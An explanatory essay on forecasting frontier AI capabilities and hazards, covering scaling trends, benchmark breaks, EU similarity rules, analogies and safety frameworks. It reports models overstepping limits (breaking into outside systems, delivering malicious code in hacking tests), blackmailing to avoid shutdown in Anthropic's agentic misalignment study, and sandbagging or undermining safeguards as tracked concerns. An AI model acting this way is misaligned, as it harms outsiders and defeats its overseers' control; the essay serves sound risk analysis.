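### Where extrapolation has worked

The most reliable forecasts concern a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. OpenAI later used this regularity to forecast GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, it fitted a curve of the form

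loss = a × C^(−b) + c

where C is the computing power used in training and a, b and c are constants. It fitted the curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI had trained the small models by the same method as the large one, so they were alike by design in nearly everything but size.

Forecasting which tasks a model can do is harder than forecasting how well it predicts text. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But its report on GPT-4 also describes a task that required judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing steadily worse on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

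The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete has also grown at a fairly steady rate. METR, an evaluation group, estimates this length, measured in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calculates from METR's results that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed the figure only to 4.0 months, so extending METR's recent trend would have predicted that model's result well.

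The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point, though. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, covered the years since 2019 and gave a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace the length grows about 11-fold in two years, compared with more than 50-fold at a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Steinhardt's anchors

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 against relying too heavily on current models to predict future ones. His series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, takes its name from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that changes in quantity can lead to unexpected changes in kind. Steinhardt wrote that machine learning systems had already changed in kind as they grew, so people should expect more such changes.

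Steinhardt noticed that most discussions of how AI might fail took either existing systems or humans as their starting point, or "anchor". *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) adds thought experiments, mainly ones that imagine an idealised optimiser, a system that pursues its objective perfectly, and ask what it would do. He thinks all three anchors have weaknesses but that using three is much better than using two.

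If a hacking exercise could not be completed by permitted means, a human professional would report that it was broken, while an ideal optimiser would take any route to the flag, permitted or not. In its worst runs on such an exercise, Mythos 5 behaved more like the optimiser. Using an existing model as the anchor would have led to the same warning if anyone had tried it, because the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed boundaries even more often when Anthropic eventually ran the test. On other questions the optimiser is a poor guide. For example, Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models worked, which one would not expect of a perfect optimiser.

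Steinhardt concluded from thought experiments that future systems would have important failure modes that no existing system had, and that these might appear too quickly for developers to wait and see. But he also thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones, and called this his biggest disagreement with people who reason mainly from thought experiments.

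The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each anchor. One of the three predictions will often look right afterwards, so the method helps forecasters only if they settle the weights beforehand. Still, the method makes them notice when their confidence comes from a single template.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Later in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In simple arithmetic, for instance, scores for versions of GPT-3 stayed near zero up to about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply.

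Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the researcher gives credit only if every digit is right. The score is then p^10, if errors in different digits are independent:

| Accuracy per digit | Share of answers entirely right |
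|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement can look like a sudden leap when the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. When Schaeffer's team rescored models' answers with measures that gave partial credit, many of the apparent leaps became smooth curves.

This helped forecasters, because the right measure could reveal progress before the all-or-nothing headline score did. It was less reassuring about the hazards themselves. The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since an attacker who completes nine-tenths of the steps in a break-in may get nothing.

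AISI staff built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. Someone tracking only the average would have seen a large but unremarkable improvement and missed that a model had completed the attack for the first time.

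### Two trends that broke in 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies growth of nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

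Before these models arrived, AISI's staff had a reasonable argument that the trend was solid, because leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the estimate did not depend on any one model already in the data, but it could not show that the next model would follow the same trend.

AISI also can't tell how far above the trend the new models are. Only six tasks in its set would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process, so these tasks can't distinguish it from a stronger model.

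Even versions of the same model can differ in capability. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete a simulated attack on a network with industrial equipment. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts. The later version also completed a separate 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, double the first version's rate.

The other break was larger. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ordinary people can solve all of them. At the launch in March 2026 the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. The next models gave no sign of a change, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put both below half a percent. Then the scores of successive OpenAI models on the official test went as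 follows:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the fourth score on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the last score and says that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 81.2%. For most of these models, the previous model's score was a very poor guide to the new one.

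Part of the jump comes from the scoring, as Schaeffer would have suspected. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human player needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. A model that solves every level in twice as many moves as the human scores 25%. If a model were equally efficient on every level, a rise in score from 7.8% to 62.7% would mean going from 28% of human efficiency to 79%, which is still a big change, but closer to threefold than eightfold.

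The test conditions had also made earlier models look weaker than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, as its own products do, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize leaves out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. With settings like these, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

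Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. But a forecaster who took 7.8% as a measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could learn to do was already wrong about that model, and so had the wrong basis for predicting the next one. Special preparation can make an even larger difference. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around similar games, but in another it scored 0.0% with or without the software.

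A change of method can also end a long period of little progress. On the first ARC test, from 2019, models improved little for years as developers made them bigger. The improvement came when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. Someone who expected the next model to be a larger version of the last would have been right for five years and then badly wrong. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had also trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its first two tests. If a company can remove a weakness by deciding to work on it, the weaknesses of earlier models partly reflect what companies had not yet tried.

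*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the previous test in May 2025. The winning entry in the competition that ended in 2026 scored 91.25% on it, though competitors build their systems specially for the test. A forecaster who looked at how long such tests usually last, rather than at the latest model's score, would have been less surprised.

### Tendencies can change in either direction

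A forecaster can expect the next model to be at least as good as the last at most things. How it will tend to behave when it has a choice is harder to predict from earlier models, because training can make a tendency stronger or weaker.

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Predicting the new model's result on this test from the old one's would have been far too pessimistic.

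But GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking challenges, so it would have been too optimistic to treat the 0% as a general fact about the model. Both tests concern a model overstepping its task, and the good result on one did not carry over to the other, even though the model was the same.

The next version seems to have been worse in some ways. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a failing he had thought was in the past. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. Steady improvement in behaviour over several models is therefore a less reliable guide to the next model's behaviour than steady improvement in ability is to its ability.

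### Rules that rely on similarity

Testing every model from scratch is expensive, so regulators and developers let some assessments carry over from earlier models. The clearest example is in the European Union's code of practice, which companies that make general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small.

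Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how it works. A company first needs a "safe reference model". This is either a model that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or one that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it passes three tests:

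- After looking for risks, the company does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario".
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- There are "no known differences in the model's characteristics" that the company could reasonably foresee causing a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

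A model that passes does not need evaluation by independent outsiders. The company also does not have to publish summaries of the model's risk assessment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The benchmark test makes these rules stricter than they sound. A new flagship model will normally outscore its predecessor, so it won't qualify for the exemption unless its gains in ability are minor and do not materially raise the risk. The exemption mainly helps smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude's three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, together. Once the company has shown that Opus, the largest, is safe, it has little left to do for the other two if it protects them in similar ways. The clause about models from before July 2025 also matters less than it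 might seem, because most new models from leading companies would outscore those older models.

The rules work less well for tendencies. A model can score lower than another on every benchmark of ability and still be more likely to overstep its instructions, as Sonnet 4.6 was in Anthropic's programming tasks. The third test mentions tendencies but covers only known differences whose effects the company could reasonably foresee. Anthropic knew it had left out the training tasks that teach a model to accept failure, but before the incidents it would have needed unusual foresight to connect this omission with models breaking into other people's systems. Emergent misalignment from training on insecure code also surprised safety researchers.

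Saturated benchmarks can also hide a large improvement. If the reference model already gets everything right, a much stronger model will get the same score and pass. Samwald and colleagues require benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should rule out the worst cases, but even benchmarks in serious use can become saturated, as AISI's longest tasks did when Mythos Preview completed them all. The first test has a more basic weakness because it depends on the company imagining a new scenario, which a company that expects the new model to be like the old one is unlikely to do.

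Some of the code's provisions limit the harm this can do. Companies have to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that skipped parts of the assessment apparently can't become the reference for another, so small differences can't add up unnoticed from one model to the next. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the skipped work. The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far.

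Developers' early safety frameworks measured a new model's similarity to earlier ones mostly by *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first version, in May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of further training and similar improvements.

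The companies have since revised these policies, and METR (2025) has published a template for frameworks under the EU code that includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. The early thresholds of two, four and six show how little the companies agreed on when an assessment expires. A threshold based on compute would also miss a change like the one Anthropic made to Mythos 5's training, because leaving out a set of tasks does not increase the compute used to train a model.

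## Comparisons with evolution, weapons and employees

Many arguments about AI risk rely on comparisons with human evolution, nuclear weapons or disloyal employees, which have less in common with a new AI model than its predecessors do. Like comparisons with earlier models, these support a prediction only if the two cases share whatever produces the outcome.

### How to test an analogy

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to check this. She set out an analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have life. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis, have at least one moon and are subject to gravity. Earth supports life, so Mars might too.

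Reading across the columns shows what the planets have in common. Hesse also wanted people to read down the Earth column and ask whether the listed features cause life. Having a moon may have little to do with life, and the list omits liquid water, which is very important. Her other main condition was that the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to the outcome. The economist John Maynard Keynes had earlier separated the known similarities and known differences from a third group, the facts about the familiar case that nobody has yet checked in the new one. Most of the facts that mattered to Reid's argument were in that third group.

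Judging an analogy requires asking about causes, not just counting similarities. In the encyclopedia's example, "has the same colour as" for swans obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as" for line segments, but nobody would infer that line segments of equal length gather in groups because white swans do.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He was right, although he had no established causal link. But he also wrote "Let the experiment be made", which is good advice for anyone with many resemblances and no known cause.

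### Why irrelevant resemblances persuade

People tend to recall cases that look like the present one, whether or not they work the same way. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to invent a persuasive analogy for a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts are better at recalling cases that share only the underlying structure.

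Thomas Gilovich showed in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) that a superficial resemblance can also change a decision. He asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These details had no bearing on whether intervention would work, but students who read the version recalling the Second World War favoured a more interventionist response.

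The sample was small and made up of students, not policymakers, but Gilovich found a similar effect in people judging their own field. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

Larger experiments on real events have found weaker effects. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, gave people a "lesson" from history and then asked them to predict the outcome of a current event. In two of their four experiments, participants read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles or appeasement at Munich had helped cause the Second World War. Then, in what seemed to be a separate study, they read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and predicted what Iran would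 do.

Across all four experiments, with 1,282 people, the lessons moved predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Among people who knew relatively little about the current event, the effect was 0.24. The effect did not seem to depend on whether participants thought the two situations were really alike. If knowledge protects people from this effect, those forecasting the behavior of future AI systems have little protection, since even specialists know little about a system that nobody has built.

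However, analogies seem to persuade the public no more than other kinds of reasoned argument do. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reports that other reasoned justifications, such as an appeal to experts, worked just as well.

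In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) concluded that American officials used analogies to think through their 1965 decisions on Vietnam, as well as to sell decisions they had already made. Drawing on interviews and declassified documents, he found that analogies with the Korean War, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu could account for the choices they made.

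On 21 July 1965 President Johnson's advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador there, warned that not sending them risked a third world war, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" As Khong sets out the inference, Munich involved Western indolence and ended in a world war, and Vietnam also involved Western indolence, so it would end in one too.

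Indolence was dangerous in 1938 because Germany was a great power bent on conquest. To meet Hesse's test, Lodge still had to show that someone in the Vietnam conflict had both the power and the intention to start a world war, and he could not show this by pointing to the resemblance to Munich.

Khong also gives an example of analogies that helped. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914 and partly because he did not want to appear to be staging a Pearl Harbor in reverse. Both comparisons made him think about how his own plan could go wrong, and they did not have to match his situation closely to do that.

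### Human evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people use contraception and eat more sugar than is good for them. Some researchers infer that an AI system trained to get high scores may come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls evolution the central analogy for his view that a system's abilities could suddenly extend far beyond its training without its good behaviour extending as far.

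| | Human evolution | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Selection keeps genes that lead to more descendants, whatever the person wants | Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whatever the model's reasons |
| Different | Selection changes genes, and each brain then learns for itself | Training directly changes the network that produces the behaviour |
| Different | Nobody chose the goal or checked on progress | Developers choose the data, test the model and can retrain it |
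| Unknown for AI | People have lasting desires of their own | A model may or may not have them |

The researcher Quintin Pope objects that the comparison with evolution doesn't fit the worry about AI, which is that a system trained in one environment will behave differently when used in another. But a modern person's brain has been learning in the modern environment since birth. On Pope's account, prehistoric and modern people are like two training runs of the same design on different data, so different results are unsurprising.

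The reply is that evolution shaped the genome, not the adult brain. Much of the human genome took shape in the ancestral environment and now operates almost unchanged in the modern one, which is the situation that worries people about AI. People do not have to learn to like sugar, for example.

The dispute is over whether a trained model corresponds to the human genome or to an adult brain. If it is like the genome, what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to what a model learns after training, though today's models learn far less after training than a person does in a lifetime. If it is like the adult brain, Pope is right that the environments belong to separate training runs. Neither match is close enough to justify much confidence in conclusions drawn from it.

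This dispute does not affect the causal question of whether rewarding results leaves open what a system is aiming for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained a program on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin without further training. The program often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had played well in training, but no one could tell from its training score whether it had learned to seek the coin or to go right.

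This is a much better reason than human evolution to take the hazard seriously, because the same program was in both environments. It still doesn't show how common the problem is in frontier models, which train on far more varied data.

The comparison with evolution is useful because it leads people to ask what was always true in training but will stop being true later. Someone who had asked this about Mythos 5, whose training included many simulations, might have thought to test how the model behaved when it reached the real internet.

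A forecaster relying on the comparison with evolution could overlook cases where training succeeds, as when a model learns to flatter because users reward flattery. The comparison also doesn't help with people who deliberately misuse a well-behaved model. It encourages the idea that a model has a fixed inner drive, like hunger, which fits poorly with the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues found.

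### Nuclear weapons

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared an AI takeover to nuclear war because everyone would lose in either case. The comparison supports a hope that rival governments will cooperate to prevent a takeover. The prospect of shared loss could lead them to do so, since fear of mutual destruction is a large part of why nuclear powers have avoided war with each other.

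But this works only if governments believe in the danger. After Hiroshima, governments knew that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. A government that doubts an AI system could escape its control, or thinks only its rival's system would, may see a race it can win. The analogy therefore assumes agreement about the danger, which people still dispute in the case of AI.

People also use the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue that governments can control who has advanced AI. The comparison fits training a model better than it fits controlling the model afterwards. Making a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can produce and which takes large facilities. Training a frontier model similarly takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But a trained model is a file, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place.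 The Soviet Union detected South Africa's nuclear test site in 1977, whereas someone who stole a model would not need a test site that other countries could detect.

A bomb also does nothing until someone decides to use it. Thinking of AI as a weapon draws attention to arms races, theft and reckless leaders, which may all matter, but away from harm that builds up through ordinary use and from systems that act in ways nobody ordered, as the models did in the 2026 security incidents. Hinton is worried about systems taking control, so he clearly does not mean that AI, like a bomb, acts only when someone uses it, but his listeners may draw that conclusion.

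The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers to compare AI with an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads. This analogy accounts for copying better than the nuclear one does. But it is a poor guide to how AI initially spreads, because companies have a commercial reason to distribute useful models as widely as possible and none to release a virus.

### Employees who turn against the organisation

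AI agents now read a company's email, run its software and act on its behalf, much as staff do. In a 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, Anthropic compared agents that behave harmfully to a trusted employee who begins to work against the company. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

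Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced or to pursue their assigned goals. The study shows that models could behave like disloyal employees under that pressure, but it does not measure how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a narrower comparison in October 2026. According to The Next Web, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

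Nadella's version passes Hesse's test more easily because it relies on access. The password to the payroll system lets an employee do damage whatever their reasons, and the same is true of a model with the password. A company can therefore work out what a model could do to it without knowing how the model thinks.

Predicting when a model will do damage is harder. Employees turn on their employers over money, resentment, ideology or threats, and the prospect of losing their jobs or going to prison deters most of them. The experiment doesn't show why the model resorted to blackmail. It may have been responding to a grievance, since the executive's plan to shut it down resembles a dismissal, or it may have been following a familiar kind of story in which someone discovers a damaging secret just before a deadline. These explanations lead to different predictions about less dramatic situations.

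A more important weakness in the comparison became visible a year later. An insider threat endangers the insider's own employer, but in the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, the models mostly attacked outsiders while trying to finish their assigned tasks. A closer comparison would be an overzealous employee who breaks the law to meet a target, and a company looking only for disloyalty would not look for that.

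Employees also differ from one another. If one accountant in a thousand would steal under some circumstance, a company with ten accountants will probably never find out. Copies of the same model, however, are likely to share the same weakness at every company that uses it. Someone who pictures each agent as a separate employee will tend to underestimate the chance that many fail at once, or that a copy reviewing another's work misses the same mistakes.

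### Whether to do without analogies

Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, argued in 2024 that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He collected comparisons with aliens, octopuses, the sorcerer's apprentice and much else. He thinks such analogies give listeners a detailed but false picture, even when the speaker only means to illustrate a point, and that people choose them for the impression they make.

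One of his targets was a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when small but maul you as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. People raise and train all of these animals, and the choice of animal determines whether the story ends well. He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows that careful raising *can* fail, but it gives no reason to think failure is likely. That depends on whether AI systems are more like chimpanzees or dogs, which was the original question.

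The same distinction applies to human evolution. A single case shows that selection can produce creatures with goals of their own, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens. Barnett adds that one could equally compare the way AI systems acquire goals to the way people learn during their lives, and that this comparison would probably be less worrying.

Barnett wants detailed arguments about AI systems themselves instead. He expects people to build AI systems to fill human roles, train them on human culture, and select and inspect them as they spread through society. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Critics reply that this is also reasoning by analogy, with the recent past as the familiar case. The recent past can also mislead, as it did when two trends broke in 2026. Nobody has a theory of how language models think that would let a forecaster avoid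 comparisons.

The case for analogy is strongest where data are missing. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals to argue that natural selection was worth investigating. He thought the comparison made his idea probable only "in some very slight degree", and then tested whether the idea explained the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes archaeologists trying to explain why the Moche of ancient Peru marked the necks of their pots. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to identify their own pots in a shared kiln, and this comparison may be the only evidence archaeologists will ever have of what the Moche marks were for.

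Like Darwin and unlike the archaeologists, AI forecasters can usually build a small version of the situation and see what happens, as Langosco's team did with the coin. Once such an experiment exists, the analogy that suggested it adds little. Barnett's complaint is therefore fair against people who offer a comparison as evidence that a disaster is likely, but less so against those who use it to decide what to test.

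But even as a source of hypotheses, analogy influences what people look for, which its defenders tend to overlook. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for musical patterns in the light atoms gave off. The idea guided their research for years, until quantum theory provided an entirely different explanation. If people mostly recall cases that look like the present one, as the film experiment suggests, they will think to test mainly for hazards they associate with robots, weapons and scheming employees.

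Rejecting comparisons can also become a habit. Someone can dismiss any precedent by saying that a sufficiently advanced AI would be different, and no observation can refute this because nobody has built the system yet. Hesse's columns can be used to test this claim too. A person who says that AI is different should be able to name the difference and explain why it would stop the cause behind the precedent from operating. The ease of copying a model is an objection of this kind to the nuclear comparison. Someone who objects only that AI "will be much more intelligent" still needs to explain what the extra intelligence would change.

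## How familiar cases shape the list of risks in a safety framework

The strictest tests and safeguards in a developer's safety framework apply only to the hazards on its list. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google treats a model's risk as acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the framework's thresholds. Google has other policies for lesser risks, but this check would miss a severe hazard that nobody had listed.

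A hazard gets onto the list in roughly five steps. Someone has to think of it, describe how a model could cause harm, judge the harm severe enough, find a way to measure how close a model is to causing it, and set a threshold. A hazard that resembles something familiar has an advantage at most of these steps.

### The lists in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of hazard that OpenAI measures before each major release. They are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed to go beyond this framework, and promised to revise it. OpenAI apparently has not published the revision, and its *Path to Astra*, from September, still uses the 2025 framework's cyber threshold.

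OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the current version took effect in July. The EU's code of practice names four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess.

| | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | AI research and loss of control |
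|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological, chemical | Yes | No | AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological | Yes | Yes, but no risk tiers yet | Loss of control |
| Anthropic | Biological, chemical | No | No | Automated research, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
| Google | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research, misalignment |
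| EU code | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |

The first three columns come from established fields. The weapons categories come from weapons control and public health, and OpenAI's highest biological threshold refers to the US Centers for Disease Control's class of most dangerous agents. The cyber thresholds use terms from computer security, such as "zero-day" for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. Manipulation, as OpenAI describes it, mostly means influence operations and election interference, which governments were fighting long before chatbots existed.

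No such field exists for the hazard in the last column. No AI system has caused a catastrophe by improving itself, yet all three companies list some version of this hazard. They could draw on decades of argument, going back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". So a hazard can be listed without a precedent. But this one is familiar after sixty years of discussion, and a hazard with neither past cases nor a literature is much less likely to be listed.

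### From an idea to a threshold

Companies look for hazards mainly by asking people who already study them. Google draws on its internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. OpenAI consults academics, specialists, industry bodies and the US government. This works well for biological weapons, which some people have studied for their whole careers, but a harm that nobody has noticed yet has no experts to consult. Heuer's "hardening of the categories" is relevant here, as is Anthropic's admission that its tests had never included the kind of exercise that led to the 2026 incidents.

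Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria and on Anthropic's as the model for some of its reports. The similarity of the companies' lists is therefore weaker evidence that the lists are right than if each company had written its own independently.

The second step is to describe a path to harm. OpenAI requires one before it will track a hazard, and Google derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths". For a biological weapon, OpenAI tests five stages: forming the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. Specialists knew these stages before language models existed, but for a new kind of hazard, someone has to work out the stages first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this for six risks, including environmental and geopolitical ones that the companies'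 frameworks leave out. However, it chose all six because people commonly discuss them.

In April 2025, one hazard that OpenAI considered got stuck at this step. A model might carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI put this ability among its "Research Categories", for hazards that need more study, because its account of how the harm would come about was not mature enough for full tracking. The framework even mentions models that might get past the barriers around their test environments. The hazard became important fifteen months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

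Full tracking might not have prevented that. Cyberattacks were already a Tracked Category, and the company said in its August post that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The case does show that a company can think of a hazard and still be unprepared for it.

The companies set very different thresholds for severity. The Preparedness Framework covers only risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's policy concerns existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

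Past disasters make it easier to judge how severe a risk could be. Anthropic compares the worst biological weapons to COVID-19, which already showed how much harm a pandemic can do. Someone who proposes an unfamiliar hazard has no comparable event to point to. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a new risk may call for significant safeguards even though the harm has never happened.

How a harm is distributed matters as well as its size. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot contributes to 200 deaths a year, each in a different household. The total is four times the figure of 50, but no single incident involves more than one death. OpenAI's definition does not strictly exclude such a flaw, because it uses the word "including", but someone applying it will naturally look for something like an attack or an epidemic.

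Two of the Preparedness Framework's five criteria affect which kinds of risk make its list. A harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", so that people feel it at once or nobody can feasibly stop or repair it. Harms from weapons fit this criterion well, but many slow harms don't meet it. A harm must also be "net new", which means that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. This criterion favors unprecedented hazards and is most likely to exclude old harms that AI makes somewhat more common.

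The remaining criteria are that the harm is plausible, severe and measurable. OpenAI counts a harm as measurable if a test of the model's *capabilities* can closely track the potential for it. A dangerous tendency fits this criterion poorly, because a model may be able to do something and almost never do it. OpenAI does include tendencies in two Research Categories, but both concern threats to the framework's own tests and protections. One covers models that deliberately do badly on tests, and the other covers models that undermine their safeguards.

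Familiar hazards can also be left out because they are hard to measure. Nuclear weapons are a familiar hazard, but OpenAI moved them to its Research Categories, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

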